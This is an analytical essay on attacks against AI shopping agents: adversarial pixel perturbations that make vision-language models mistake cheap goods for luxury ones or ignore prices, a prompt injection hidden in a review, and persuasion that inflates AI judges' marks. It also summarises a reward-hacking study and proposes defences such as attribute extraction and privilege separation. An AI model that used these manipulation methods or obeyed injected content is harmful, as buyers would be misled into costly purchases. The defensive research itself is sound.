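A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A perturbation changes these numbers slightly. In most of the shopping experiments, each number could change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. A product picture of 157 by 220 pixels contains about 104,000 such numbers, and the attack relies on there being so many.

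Suppose part of a model scores how much a picture looks like a luxury watch by multiplying each number by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. If every number can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

A small change raises a weighted sum most when each number moves in the direction of its weight's sign. If the $n$ weights are similar in size, the effect of this coordinated change grows with $n$, while the effect of random noise of the same strength grows only with $\sqrt n$ because most of it cancels out. For 104,000 numbers, the coordinated change has roughly 320 times the effect of the noise. Real models are not simple sums, but over very small changes they behave enough like them for the argument to work. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

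An attacker can also choose what the model misidentifies an item as. A VLM first passes a picture through an image encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar meanings get similar embeddings. CLIP, a widely used public encoder from OpenAI, was trained on pictures and their captions, so its embedding of a watch photograph is close to its embedding of the word "watch". A perturbation can move the embedding of a cheap watch's photograph towards that of a Rolex while the picture looks almost the same to a person.

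A seller can't inspect ChatGPT's image encoder but can download a public one, such as CLIP. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that images altered to mislead public encoders also misled commercial models. They attribute this to basic visual features that different models share. Alterations that make a model misrecognise an object transfer to other models more reliably than those meant to make it obey a hidden command.

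Attacks still carry over imperfectly from public models to commercial ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes weaker results on commercial models to their greater difference from the public ones, and combines several public models to compensate. But in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), two methods each succeeded at least 98% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the GPT-6 models, one method trailed the other by 24 to 32 percentage points, so resistance depends on both the model and the attack. Those tests concerned general image recognition, not shopping, and allowed pixel changes of up to 16.

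### A candy watch and a false Rolex

Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich published their shopping cases in May 2026. In one, they asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between images of a $50 entry-level watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock. All six recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the cheap watch's image to match a $10,000 Rolex Submariner, all six switched to the cheap watch.

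They also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, on a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch". They had replaced one product's picture with an image of a toy candy watch, altered to match an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than its competitors. The rest of the listing was unchanged, so it probably still described a real smartwatch, which would have made the mistake easier.

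The same technique can hurt a rival. All six models chose a $400 Apple Watch over a $280 Samsung watch, but most switched to the Samsung when the Apple Watch's image was altered to look like a candy watch to them. No pixel value changed by more than 4. A seller can't normally edit a competitor's photograph, so sabotage would require some other access to the listing.

Zhang and colleagues selected the image pairs for these case studies by hand. The success rates of 22% to 100% in the paper's summary come from tasks unrelated to shopping. The cases show that the attack can work on commercial models, but not how often it would work across a shop's catalogue. Watches are also convenient targets because their pictures contain little text. The researchers found that prominent words in an image make the attack harder, probably because the models can still read them, so a cereal box would be harder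 to disguise than a watch.

### Three attacks on an agent's choice

Three other papers tested, over many trials, attacks in which the seller controls only its own product's picture. The attack in *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) shifts the picture's overall meaning. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) introduces PRAC, which draws a model's attention to one product in a grid. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) introduces PriceBlind, which leads an agent to buy an expensive item after the user has asked for the cheapest.

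| | TRAP | PRAC | PriceBlind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller must know | Rivals' pictures and the agent's answers to repeated tests | The inner workings of the agent's model or its base model, and the type of page grid | The inner workings of the agent's model or similar public ones, and the page layout |
| Options shown | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Open models tested | LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B, Mistral Small 3.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi-VL, EvoCUA-8B | Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.6, each running a phone agent |
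| Target's selection share before | Mostly below 25% | 20.7% | 4% |
| Target's selection share after | Above 25% for every picture | 83.7% | 82% and 79% |
| Result on commercial models | Not tested | Close to no effect | 35% to 41%, from 2% |

TRAP reports a success rate of 100%, but this means only that each altered picture won more than 25 of its 100 trials against three rivals. A picture of exactly average appeal would do that about 45% of the time by luck. The search also runs for up to 20 rounds and stops once a version reaches the threshold, which gives the picture more chances to pass by luck. Kang and colleagues report that success stayed high when they raised the threshold, so luck doesn't explain the whole result.

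TRAP started with deliberately poor versions of everyday photographs from a research dataset, not real product listings. It moved their embeddings towards ideas such as "luxury" and had an image generator redraw the pictures. The result can differ visibly from the original, so TRAP is closer to restaging a photograph than to adding an invisible pattern. When Seip and Hein tried TRAP in their mock shop, its pictures often looked unnatural. Models chose products with TRAP pictures 17.6% of the time, less often than the unaltered versions.

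PRAC instead acts on the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of the input as it writes each word of its answer. The perturbation increased the target product's average share of the attention given to the page from 6.4% to 21.2%. The model doesn't have to mistake the product for something else, because the competing products have less influence on the answer.

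Seip and Hein tested 40 fashion pictures, placing each in every position of a five-product grid among changing competitors. The attacker, like a real seller, couldn't choose the position or the neighbouring products. On the logit scale, the rise in selection rate from 20.7% to 83.7% equals about 3 units of utility, compared with 1.27 for the searched photographs that Cherep and colleagues tested on Gemini 3 Pro. Writing "Choose this product" across the picture, which any shopper would notice, raised the selection rate to only 35.5%.

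The mock shop showed no prices, so the photographs had more influence than they normally would. On a mock accommodation site that showed prices, ratings and room types for eight listings, PRAC raised the selection share from 11.2% to 50.5%, or about 2.1 log-odds units. This effect was smaller than in the mock shop, but the pictures also took up less of the screen, so the extra information may not be the cause.

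PRAC's main limitation is that the attacker needs access to the model's internal attention weights. Many companies build agents on public models, and the altered images worked almost as well on three of four adapted versions. On the fourth, the selection share fell to between 35% and 58%. But images computed using three public models together had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4-nano chose the altered products slightly less often than the originals.

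PriceBlind is the most direct test of whether a picture can override a user's instructions. Each of its 200 simulated pages, modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, showed one item for $10 to $50 and another for $200 to $2,000. The image perturbation moved the expensive item's embedding towards those of cheap goods, which weakened the link between its appearance and its price, and also steered the agent's click towards the item. With the perturbation, the agent chose the expensive item 82% of the time, up from 4%, while random noise of the same strength raised the rate only to 7%.

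Qian and Kang read the agents' explanations for some of the wrong purchases. In 45% of these cases, the agent acknowledged the price but dismissed it, as in "Although this item is $499, it looks like the basic option". In 30%, it ignored the price, and in 25% it assigned a neighbouring item's price to the target. A model's explanation doesn't reliably show what caused its choice, but these errors are consistent with the image having weakened the effect of the price.

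A specific request protected agents from misleading cues in earlier experiments, but it helped less here. In a supplementary test, the attack succeeded about 68% of the time when the user asked for an item strictly under $50, compared with 91% for a "budget-friendly option". The results of 35% to 41% for commercial models come from a simpler set-up in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw one screenshot and chose where to click. The models had no later step at which to notice the price, and all three are old by late 2026 standards.

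The main attack's rate fell from 82% to 52% when the agent received the page's underlying structure along with the screenshot, and to 13% when it received the structure alone. Pixel changes shouldn't affect an agent that receives no pixels, so the 13% suggests that these supplementary figures are noisy. The drop to 52% is still a reason to give an agent prices as text.

### What happens when a shop processes the picture

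Shops usually resize and compress the pictures that sellers upload, which can damage a finely computed pattern. When Seip and Hein applied ordinary JPEG compression, PRAC's selection shares fell to between 19% and 28%, close to their level without an attack. After they designed the perturbation to withstand compression, the average share recovered to 41%. PriceBlind lost only 10 points under stronger compression, but it involved just two items and a known layout.

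*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested images built to survive such processing. An agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B had to find a requested product among five cards. An altered photograph on a wrong card misled the agent on 62% of 60 pages, and on 52% after the researchers had shrunk, compressed and enlarged the photograph. However, the changes were perceptible because pixel values could move by up to 64, eight times PRAC's limit.

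Two people could identify the products in those altered photographs as accurately as in the originals, so a reviewer might see a poor-quality picture without suspecting an attack. Even changes within the lower limits are not always invisible. Zhang and colleagues found traces in high-resolution images after changes of only 4 or 8, and Seip and Hein say that a shopper might take their altered pictures for low-quality ones.

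### How this differs from staging

When the owner of the two-room flat adds a sofa, the agent and the buyer both see it and are judging the same flat, even if they disagree about how much the sofa matters. But if a perturbation makes a $50 watch resemble a Rolex to a model, the agent is judging a product that isn't for sale. In the formula for choice, staging raises the presentation term $S$, while the perturbation corrupts the attribute term $A$. Better judgement about watches wouldn't help the agent, because its preference for a Rolex over a G-Shock may already be sensible.

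Honesty and careful instructions don't help much against these attacks either. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model in their attacks truthfully answers a question about what it perceives. Telling models to put their instructions above any commands found in images lowered PRAC's success by less than 8 points on every model Seip and Hein tested. Asking the models to reconsider their choice cut Qwen3-VL's selection share from 93% to 67% but had a much smaller effect on the other three.

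A reviewer would also have little to catch. The photograph shows the real product, the description can be entirely true, and the user asked the agent to buy a watch. A filter that looks for suspicious text or forbidden actions would find neither.

The agent's explanation can sometimes reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes so that AI models would mistake them for Nike Air Jordans. Grok recommended them over new shoes and mentioned Air Jordans by name. A user who read that answer beside the photograph would know something was wrong, but if the agent bought the shoes without explaining its choice, the user might not find out until they arrived.

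### Whether sellers would bother

For most sellers, visible staging is more practical than changes people cannot see. Cherep and colleagues showed that it takes only a plain-language instruction to an image editor. PriceBlind can compute an invisible perturbation in about 45 seconds per image on one data-centre chip. The greater obstacles are the expertise needed to make the perturbation work and the testing, which a seller would have to repeat whenever the agent's model or the shop's image processing changed.

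Suppose five equally attractive products each start with a 20% selection share. By a rough calculation, a presentation term of 1.27, as for the searched photographs, would raise one product's share to about 47%, and the 3 units from PRAC's perturbation would raise it to about 83%. If the staged picture worked on every agent and the perturbation only on some, at least 43% of agents would need to run on a vulnerable model for the perturbation to win more agent sales. These figures come from different models and experiments. The staged picture would also attract human shoppers, whom the perturbation can't influence, and a seller could use both methods on the same picture.

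Grok, ChatGPT and Muse place most orders. Grok and ChatGPT look vulnerable in Zhang and colleagues' cases, although the versions they tested are no longer current. None of these experiments tested Muse, the largest of the three.

Staging is also easier to deny, though this advantage is less clear. An owner who turned on a lamp before photographing a flat wouldn't need to explain it. An altered picture also looks like a routine upload, and a seller could blame faint noise on compression. But if an investigator compared it with the original photograph and found a pattern that makes several models identify a cheap watch as a Rolex, the seller would struggle to offer an innocent explanation.

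The attack makes most sense for a seller whose product can't compete honestly and who doesn't expect to keep the account for long. Good lighting can't make worn-out shoes better than new ones. But buyers are more likely to notice the result of a larger deception. Someone who asked for the cheapest coffee machine will probably question a $499 charge and return the machine. A seller could avoid attention by using a perturbation to win sales from nearly identical products at similar prices, but a better photograph can also win those sales.

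## Extracting attributes before setting a value

In most of the experiments so far, one model both read the seller's listing and made the decision. Attribute extraction splits the job between two, so that the model that sees the made bed and the lamplight never sets a price. For the two-room flat, it would work like this:

1. Before opening any listing, write down the attributes that matter to the buyer and how to measure each one, such as floor area in square metres, a working lift (yes or no), and the kitchen's condition on a scale of 1 to 5 with a description of every level.
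2. Show one model the listing and have it fill in one row of a table. Beside each value it records its evidence, such as a quoted sentence or the number of a photograph. If the listing offers no evidence, it enters "unknown".
3. Pass the values, but not the listing or the quoted evidence, to a second model or a formula.
4. Have this valuer estimate what the flat is worth without seeing the asking price or any other flat.
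5. Do the same for the other flats, then compare each estimate with the asking price.

An agent that chose its attributes after opening the listings could see a picture of a roof terrace and add roof terraces to its criteria. The evidence isn't passed on from step 3 because it contains the seller's own words, but the user can check it later. Valuing the flats one at a time also prevents decoys from affecting the valuation, since they work only when the valuer sees them beside the option they are meant to make look better.

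Step 4 withholds the asking price because warnings protect poorly against anchors. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a warning and step-by-step reasoning on one model and one task, and neither reduced the influence of an earlier score. Withholding the price has a drawback, since an asking price also carries information.

Parts of step 2 already exist. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) includes a task in which AI agents extract attributes from Amazon listings. They copy each value exactly as written and use a fixed answer when no value is stated. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an AI judge that gave high marks to answers that asserted their own correctness. The marks fell when the judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion and give no credit for bare assertions. However, a quotation from a listing only confirms that the seller made the claim.

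### Precedents in human judgement

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers who rated a soldier highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the others too, more than the qualities themselves could explain. He called this the halo effect. Good lamps in a staged photograph have a similar effect when they make a kitchen look newer.

Daniel Kahneman worked on this problem in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for combat recruits. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and it predicted almost nothing. He had them score six traits from factual questions instead, finishing each trait before starting the next. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions. An intuitive overall rating did too, provided the interviewers made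 it after the six scores.

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned the idea into the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). A board considering an acquisition, for example, would agree in advance on the assessments it needs, have people make each one independently and from facts, and form an overall judgement only after all of them are complete. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had shown in 1979 that even crude formulas, including ones that weight every factor equally, often beat expert intuition, so the valuer in step 3 can be useful without perfect weights.

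Software can separate extracting attributes from setting a value more strictly than a board can. A director who has toured a beautiful factory can't forget it before the vote, but the model that sets the value never receives the photographs. The human evidence doesn't cover deliberate gaming, though. Kahneman's recruits didn't know the scoring sheet, so they couldn't tailor their answers to it, whereas a seller can learn which attributes an agent extracts and tailor a listing to them.

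### Keeping the seller's words from the deciding model

Security researchers arrived at the same split while trying to stop prompt injection. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed having one model read untrusted text while a second, which never sees that text, takes all the actions. This protects the second model, but a shopping agent has to base its decisions on what the text says, and the second model can't do that.

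In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading model return only whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can hold a sentence such as "rank this flat first". Their shopping agent reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The deciding model saw only the median scores and the number of reviews.

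A test of the design used GPT-4o and 500 shopping requests. The attack hid a message in one review of the right product, saying the product was banned and the agent must leave the page. This drove the unprotected agent away from 31.7% of the products it would otherwise have found, and the protected agent from none. Without an attack, the two agents fully satisfied about the same share of requests, 21.8% and 22.4%. The deciding model still read the rest of the page, including the product description, so the design would protect a buyer from a malicious reviewer but not from the seller.

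Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to web pages in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their software covers the untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent can query an isolated model about the hidden content, but that model can answer only in permitted formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 largely maintained their success rates as agents on ten mock websites, while the median cost of a task rose by 5% to 84%. The site's owner or another model must first mark which parts are untrusted. When a model did this for Booking.com using only the page's structure, it missed about 6% of the element groups it should have covered.

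*L3M* (2026) has a good rule for the "unknown" entry. Its isolated reader answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the software records "unclear" if the reader gives any other reply, crashes or times out. A listing that confuses the reader can therefore leave an attribute unknown, but it can't add a new kind of entry to the table.

An answer can fit any of these formats and still be false. A listing that says "Enter 5 for condition" may get a 5, which is a valid number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion formally, finding that splitting the agent stops injected text from adding actions but not from changing a value the agent later uses. Nikolić and colleagues describe the version that matters most in shopping, in which one of several options misleads the reader and the agent picks it.

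### A formula for the leak

The hedonic equation shows how much influence can return this way. Suppose the valuer is a formula with weights $\beta_k$. It needs the true attributes $x_k$ but receives the extracted ones, $\hat x_k=x_k+e_k$, where $e_k$ is the extraction error. Let $P^*$ be the formula's estimate from a correct table and $\hat P$ its estimate from the extracted one. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels everything except the errors:

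$$\ln\hat P-\ln P^*=\sum_k\beta_k\hat x_k-\sum_k\beta_kx_k=\sum_k\beta_ke_k$$

The leak is the sum of each attribute's weight times its extraction error. Some of those errors would occur anyway, so staging's share is the difference between the errors with and without it:

$$L=\sum_k\beta_k\left(e_k^{\text{staged}}-e_k^{\text{empty}}\right)$$

A model that values the flat in one step has this leak and a second one, because the sofa can also raise its valuation directly, by $\gamma S$, where $S$ is the amount of staging. Extracting attributes first removes $\gamma S$ but leaves $L$.

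Extracting attributes into a table first can remove a large effect of presentation. In Buecheler and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% premium for headphones described with the "keep" wording over the "return" wording, but a table would list the same 10% return rate for both pairs. A yellow frame, clouds behind a sofa and the word "inviting" have no column, so they can affect the valuation only by changing what the first model enters in other columns.

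Staging can still raise a valuation when the valuer sees only the extracted attributes and no photographs. Suppose staging lifts a flat's condition score by half a point, and a full point is worth 6% of the price. The valuation then rises by $0.5\times0.06=0.03$, or about 3%, which is $9,000 on a $300,000 flat.

A longer table of soft attributes gives staging more ways in. The next figures are also invented.

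| Attribute | Worth | Error from staging | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, from the land registry | 0.7% per 1% of area | none | 0% |
| Condition, 1 to 5 | 6% per point | +0.5 points | 3% |
| Natural light, 1 to 5 | 2% per point | +0.5 points | 1% |
| Recently renovated, yes or no | 5% for "yes" | wrong "yes" in one case in five | 1% |

The total is 5%, or about $15,000 on the same flat. Random errors in three columns would partly cancel, but these are all in the same direction because the same lamps cause them. Kahneman's rule of scoring one trait at a time helps less here than it did with recruits, since separate calls to the model would all include the same bright photograph. Staging doesn't affect the floor area because that figure comes from the registry. If the extractor estimated it from the pictures, it might mistakenly judge furnished rooms to be larger, as people do.

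### Which columns leak

Subjective attributes such as condition are the hardest to protect from staging. Koch and colleagues' neural network often put homes in the wrong condition class. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) also notes that AI raters in earlier studies tended to bunch their scores near the middle of the scale. A flat that deserves a 1 then gets a 2 without any staging, and one that deserves a 5 gets a 4. Bunching may also limit how far better lighting can raise a score, but it still benefits the owner of a neglected flat. Defining each level more precisely should help, because lighting has less effect on whether a flat meets "cupboard doors hang straight and the worktop has no burns" than on whether it seems to be in "good condition".

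A yes-or-no column can introduce its own errors if the model marks "yes" too readily. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports on a weaker AI judge that checked answers against lists of criteria. Compared with a panel of stronger models, it wrongly credited 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly refused 4.4%. For medical criteria, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. Extracting "has a lift" from a listing is a similar task. If extractors have the same bias, their mistakes will favour the seller more often than the buyer, and $L$ will be positive even on average.

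Extraction can copy false claims into the table along with true ones. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, added one factual-sounding sentence about stock or a product's lineage to a listing. On a Gemini Flash-Lite model, this moved the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of trials. The same kind of claim worked on all seventeen Google models they tested, though a model from another company switched only 1.2% of the time. A table with no column for lineage would drop the sentence. A table with a column called "current model, yes or no" would record it as a fact, and the deciding model would not see the original wording, which might have made it suspicious. Step 2 does at least identify the claims that need checking.

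An invisible perturbation gets in the same way, by making the first model write "Rolex" in the brand column.

Sellers can also exploit missing attributes. Suppose damp lowers a flat's value by 10% and a fifth of flats have it. A valuer that treats "unknown" as average takes off 2%. The owner of a damp flat that would be worth $300,000 dry can then crop the stain out of the picture and lose 2% instead of 10%, a gain of $24,000. The standard answer, which the economist Paul Milgrom worked out in 1981, is for buyers to assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Owners of dry flats then have a reason to show their walls, and owners of damp flats gain nothing by hiding the stain. An agent could do the same, or ask the seller before valuing the flat. Assuming the worst would, however, undervalue dry flats whose owners simply forgot to show the walls.

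Leaving an attribute off the list entirely is a worse gap. If a flat is above a nightclub and the table has no column for noise, the valuation won't account for it.

Finally, if a model sets the value, the arrangement of the table can affect the result. Allouah and colleagues found position effects in lists of product data without images, so a model that receives all the rows at once may favour some of them. Valuing one row at a time avoids this. Column order is a separate problem. In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), users asked for a product with two qualities, such as a light and long-lasting laptop, without saying which mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the product that was best on the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 runs. When the researchers swapped the order, it bought the one that was best on the new first quality in 41 of 50. A formula gives the same answer in any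 order, which is a good reason to prefer one for step 4.

### How accurate extraction is

Researchers at Amazon and McGill University published recent figures for product text. Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain*, measured extraction with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, and recall is the share of the available values that the model found:

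$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The best scores on the three datasets were 0.89, 0.88 and 0.88. If precision and recall are equal, roughly one extracted value in eight is wrong. The largest dataset averages 16 attributes per product type, so a typical row could contain two mistakes.

That may be too pessimistic, because Glavas and colleagues found that the human labels on two of the datasets omit some values, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. On the third, another AI model graded the answers. An F1 score also treats all mistakes alike, although a wrong shade of grey changes a valuation much less than a wrong floor area. The leak formula requires $\beta_ke_k$ for each attribute, which extraction research rarely reports.

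In other respects the figures overstate how well extraction would work for a purchasing or appraisal agent. The best models had seen examples of the task or had extra training for it, and GPT-4 without examples scored only 0.68 and 0.62 on the two human-labelled datasets. The listings were also ordinary product text, with no photographs to interpret and no seller trying to mislead the extractor.

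The study's main invention is relevant to the independence that Kahneman wanted. A language model normally writes a row from left to right, so a mistake in one value can lead to a mistake in the next. Glavas and colleagues had the model generate all the values at once, independently of each other. With the trained models, average quality was 0.7% lower on one dataset and higher on the other two, and costs fell by up to a factor of nearly 14. A small model could process a thousand listings for about 17 cents, so a shopping agent could easily afford the extraction.

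### What the existing tests cover

No published experiment appears to have compared extracting attributes before setting a value with judging value in one step, using the same listings with and without staging. Several experiments have tested parts of the procedure.

The closest study to a direct comparison concerns résumés. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote profiles of 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one in five ways: as a plain list, with added repetition, as paragraphs, with polished prose, and with the layout scrambled as if by a faulty file conversion. An automatic check rejected any version that changed the facts. Models then scored each résumé in one step, and the researchers counted how often restyling a pair of résumés changed the verdict.

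The verdict changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model and the form of the prompt. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the stronger candidate 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its verdicts still changed. A simple formula that counted matching skills, tasks and years of experience produced no changed verdicts.

Chen and Xiao point out that the formula's perfect score follows from the design. The check guaranteed that the relevant phrases survived every rewrite, so no extraction errors were possible, which amounts to setting every $e_k$ to zero in the terms used above. The figures for the models also overstate how often the wrong person would win, because a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates and a tie that became a narrow preference counted as a change. All the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The experiment does show that one-step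 scoring has a lot of instability that extraction could remove.

Persuasive language also affects larger one-step judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added it to wrong mathematics answers, and all 14 models tested frequently inflated the marks. GPT-4o was the most resistant, with marks up to 4.2% higher. Changing the judge's instructions removed only part of the effect.

*CAVEAT* tests the first step under realistic sales pressure. Li and colleagues built nine mock marketplaces in which exactly one product best fits each request. They then added eight common sales practices, including sponsored placement, fees disclosed late and popularity cues, without changing any facts about the products. Across five model families, the share of purchases that went to the best product fell from 78.6% to 17.3%.

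In the proposed remedy, the agent turns the request into a fixed list of requirements and preferences before it browses. Before buying, it can use a separate tool to check whether it has searched enough and settled any missing or conflicting facts. With GPT-5.6 Terra, this raised the success rate from 11.7% to 66.7%, while putting the same advice in the instructions raised it only to 30%. The difference supports building the procedure into the software instead of asking the model to follow it.

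The fixed list did little by itself. In a harder shop with more than 2,000 products, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 80% of runs with both parts, 66.7% with the checking tool alone and 6.7% with the list alone. Each figure comes from 15 runs, so 6.7% is a single success. Without help, the agent never got past the first of 88 pages of results. A list of criteria can't help an agent evaluate products it never opens, and if the agent reads only the first page, the store still determines which products it compares. *CAVEAT* used the same model to read the pages and make the purchase, so it doesn't test the separation in step 3.

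Research on AI judges gives a reason to fix the list in advance. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of breaking up a judgement. The first splits the answer into claims and checks each one. The second starts from what a complete answer should contain and looks for each item, much as an extractor with a fixed list looks for a lift. On one dataset where completeness mattered, the second method was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than an overall judgement, while the first did worse than one. An agent that takes its attributes from the listing is closer to the first method. None of the answers in that test was written to manipulate the judge.

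A fixed list of criteria can make matters worse when something tries to game it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to score well on such lists. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge using the list preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the list preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight in the lists was on criteria that rewarded including something. The trained model learned to include more, and its answers became longer and less accurate.

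That comparison is uneven because the training targeted the list and not the overall judges, which would probably show weaknesses of their own if training targeted them too. But sellers will target whatever agents use. If the table rewards balconies, dishwashers and storage, listings will mention anything that could count as one. Adding columns for defects, such as damp, noise and high service charges, would at least make it harder to score well just by mentioning more features.

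### The missing experiment

A direct test could start with 200 homes that have recently sold and have photographs of their empty rooms. The researchers would paste furniture and lamps into a copy of each photograph and leave the walls, floor and fittings as they are. The house pictures from Cherep and colleagues would be less suitable, because some of their edits added pools and patios. Each home would go through four procedures:

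- one model looks at the listing and gives a value;
- one model fills in the table, then gives a value with the photographs still in view;
- one model fills in the table and a second model values the row;
- one model fills in the table and a formula values the row.

The second procedure makes it possible to measure the benefit of being methodical separately from the benefit of hiding the photographs. If it worked as well as the third, the extra model would be unnecessary.

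The main result would be the average of $\ln(\hat P_{\text{staged}}/\hat P_{\text{empty}})$ for each procedure. If repeated valuations of one listing vary by about 5%, the difference between two of them varies by about 7%, and the average over 200 homes has a standard error of about 0.5%. The smallest staging effect the experiment could reliably detect would then be about 1.5%, or somewhat larger if the effect differs a lot between homes. For products, the measure would be Buecheler and colleagues' price-equivalent.

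Some copies should show a real change, such as a new kitchen or a damp wall, because a valuer that ignored every photograph would pass a test of resistance to staging alone. A good procedure would adjust its estimate for the real change, and its estimates should also come close to the actual sale prices. In a final round, the researchers would let an image editor search for the most profitable staging against each procedure separately, since sellers will adapt their pictures to whichever method agents use.

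Extracting attributes first most likely removes most of the effect of a seller's wording but less of the effect of photographs. Most of the seller's phrases don't match any attribute being extracted, but the agent still has to judge the item's condition from the photographs.

### What the table leaves out

A table of attributes is less useful to someone who wants a beautiful flat. Two flats with the same area, condition and number of rooms can differ in their proportions, the view from the bed and the afternoon light. These qualities remain after the seller leaves, so they are attributes, but they are hard to name and visible mostly in the photographs that the procedure hides.

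*CaptionQA* (2025) tests how much information is lost when a caption replaces an image. Its questions about products cover style, pattern, fit, material and defects. When a strong enough model read the captions, most of its wrong answers came from information the captions had left out. In an extraction system, the model that sets the value likewise can't recover anything that the first model had no column for.

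How much performance an agent loses by working from restricted formats depends on the task. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent did measurably no worse when it saw reviews as numbers, but their software-repair agent solved only 45.0% of problems with restricted formats, compared with 68.3% without them, because the details of a fault are hard to express as a few numbers and categories. An agent buying printer paper would likewise lose little, but the details that matter in a home or a dress are harder to express that way.

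The table can include some of the buyer's tastes. A buyer who loves old buildings can add columns for original parquet, ceiling height and window frames. A model can check these, and furniture barely affects them. A "charm, 1 to 5" column would reflect more of what the buyer cares about, but staging would raise its score more easily than almost any other column's.

Whether to keep such a column depends on how much it tells the valuer and how far staging distorts it. Take the condition score again, at 6% per point, and suppose that true condition varies between flats by about one point. Without the column, the valuer assumes average condition and is typically off by 6%. With it, suppose ordinary reading errors are about 0.6 points and staging adds 0.5. The typical error is then

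$$6\%\times\sqrt{0.6^2+0.5^2}\approx4.7\%$$

so the column is worth keeping. If staging adds a full point, the error rises to about 7.0%, and the valuer does better without the column. A formula fitted to past sales with extracted scores would give a noisy column less weight in the first place, which reduces both the benefit and the harm.

An agent could also leave judgments of beauty to the user. It would use the table to find five flats that are sound and fairly priced, then show the user the photographs. Staging could still sway the user's choice among the five, as it sways people now, but it would have less influence on which flats the agent picked or what it advised paying for them.

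## Normalising images, screening text and checking claims

A buyer who cares about views and light needs a defence that keeps the photographs but first makes them comparable, so that the two-room flat with its sofa and lamps has no unfair advantage over an empty one.

### Editing the pictures to match

Image normalisation tries to counter staging with the same kind of tool that sellers use to do it. Cherep and colleagues told an image editor to even out whatever was irrelevant to the task in both pictures, then had a VLM choose between the results. Because the staged photographs had been changed over many rounds of search, the researchers tried both one and three passes of the editor.

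After three passes through the editor, the choice between original and searched pictures was closer to an even split than after one pass or none, but the staging still had some effect. The 40 people who took a similar test also chose the searched pictures less often after three passes. The editor apparently removed features that lead both people and models to choose a picture, though 40 people are too few for a precise comparison.

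Normalisation also made the models change their answers more often when the two pictures swapped places. This is partly a sign of success, because once a picture loses its advantage, only position and chance affect the choice. Suppose a searched picture leads by 1.27 units of utility, as in the earlier estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, and first place is worth an invented 0.5 units. If each answer has its own random part, the model changes its answer in about 37% of pairs with the lead and 53% without it. Without the lead, an agent that asked just once would often buy whichever flat came first.

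The editor also has to identify which features are irrelevant. A damp patch on a bedroom wall can look like a shadow, and an editor matching the light in two bedrooms may brighten the patch until it disappears. If damp takes 10% off the value of a $300,000 flat, that mistake could cost the buyer $30,000, which is probably more than they would have overpaid because of the staging.

Furniture is also hard to normalise. To match a furnished room with an empty one, the editor can draw a wardrobe into the empty room, which may cover a crack. Or it can remove the wardrobe from the furnished room, but then it has to invent the wall behind it, and will probably leave out any defects. A normalised picture may help a model judge which flat is more attractive, but it is poor evidence of condition. An agent should look for defects in the original photographs, for example by extracting attributes from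 them before normalising them.

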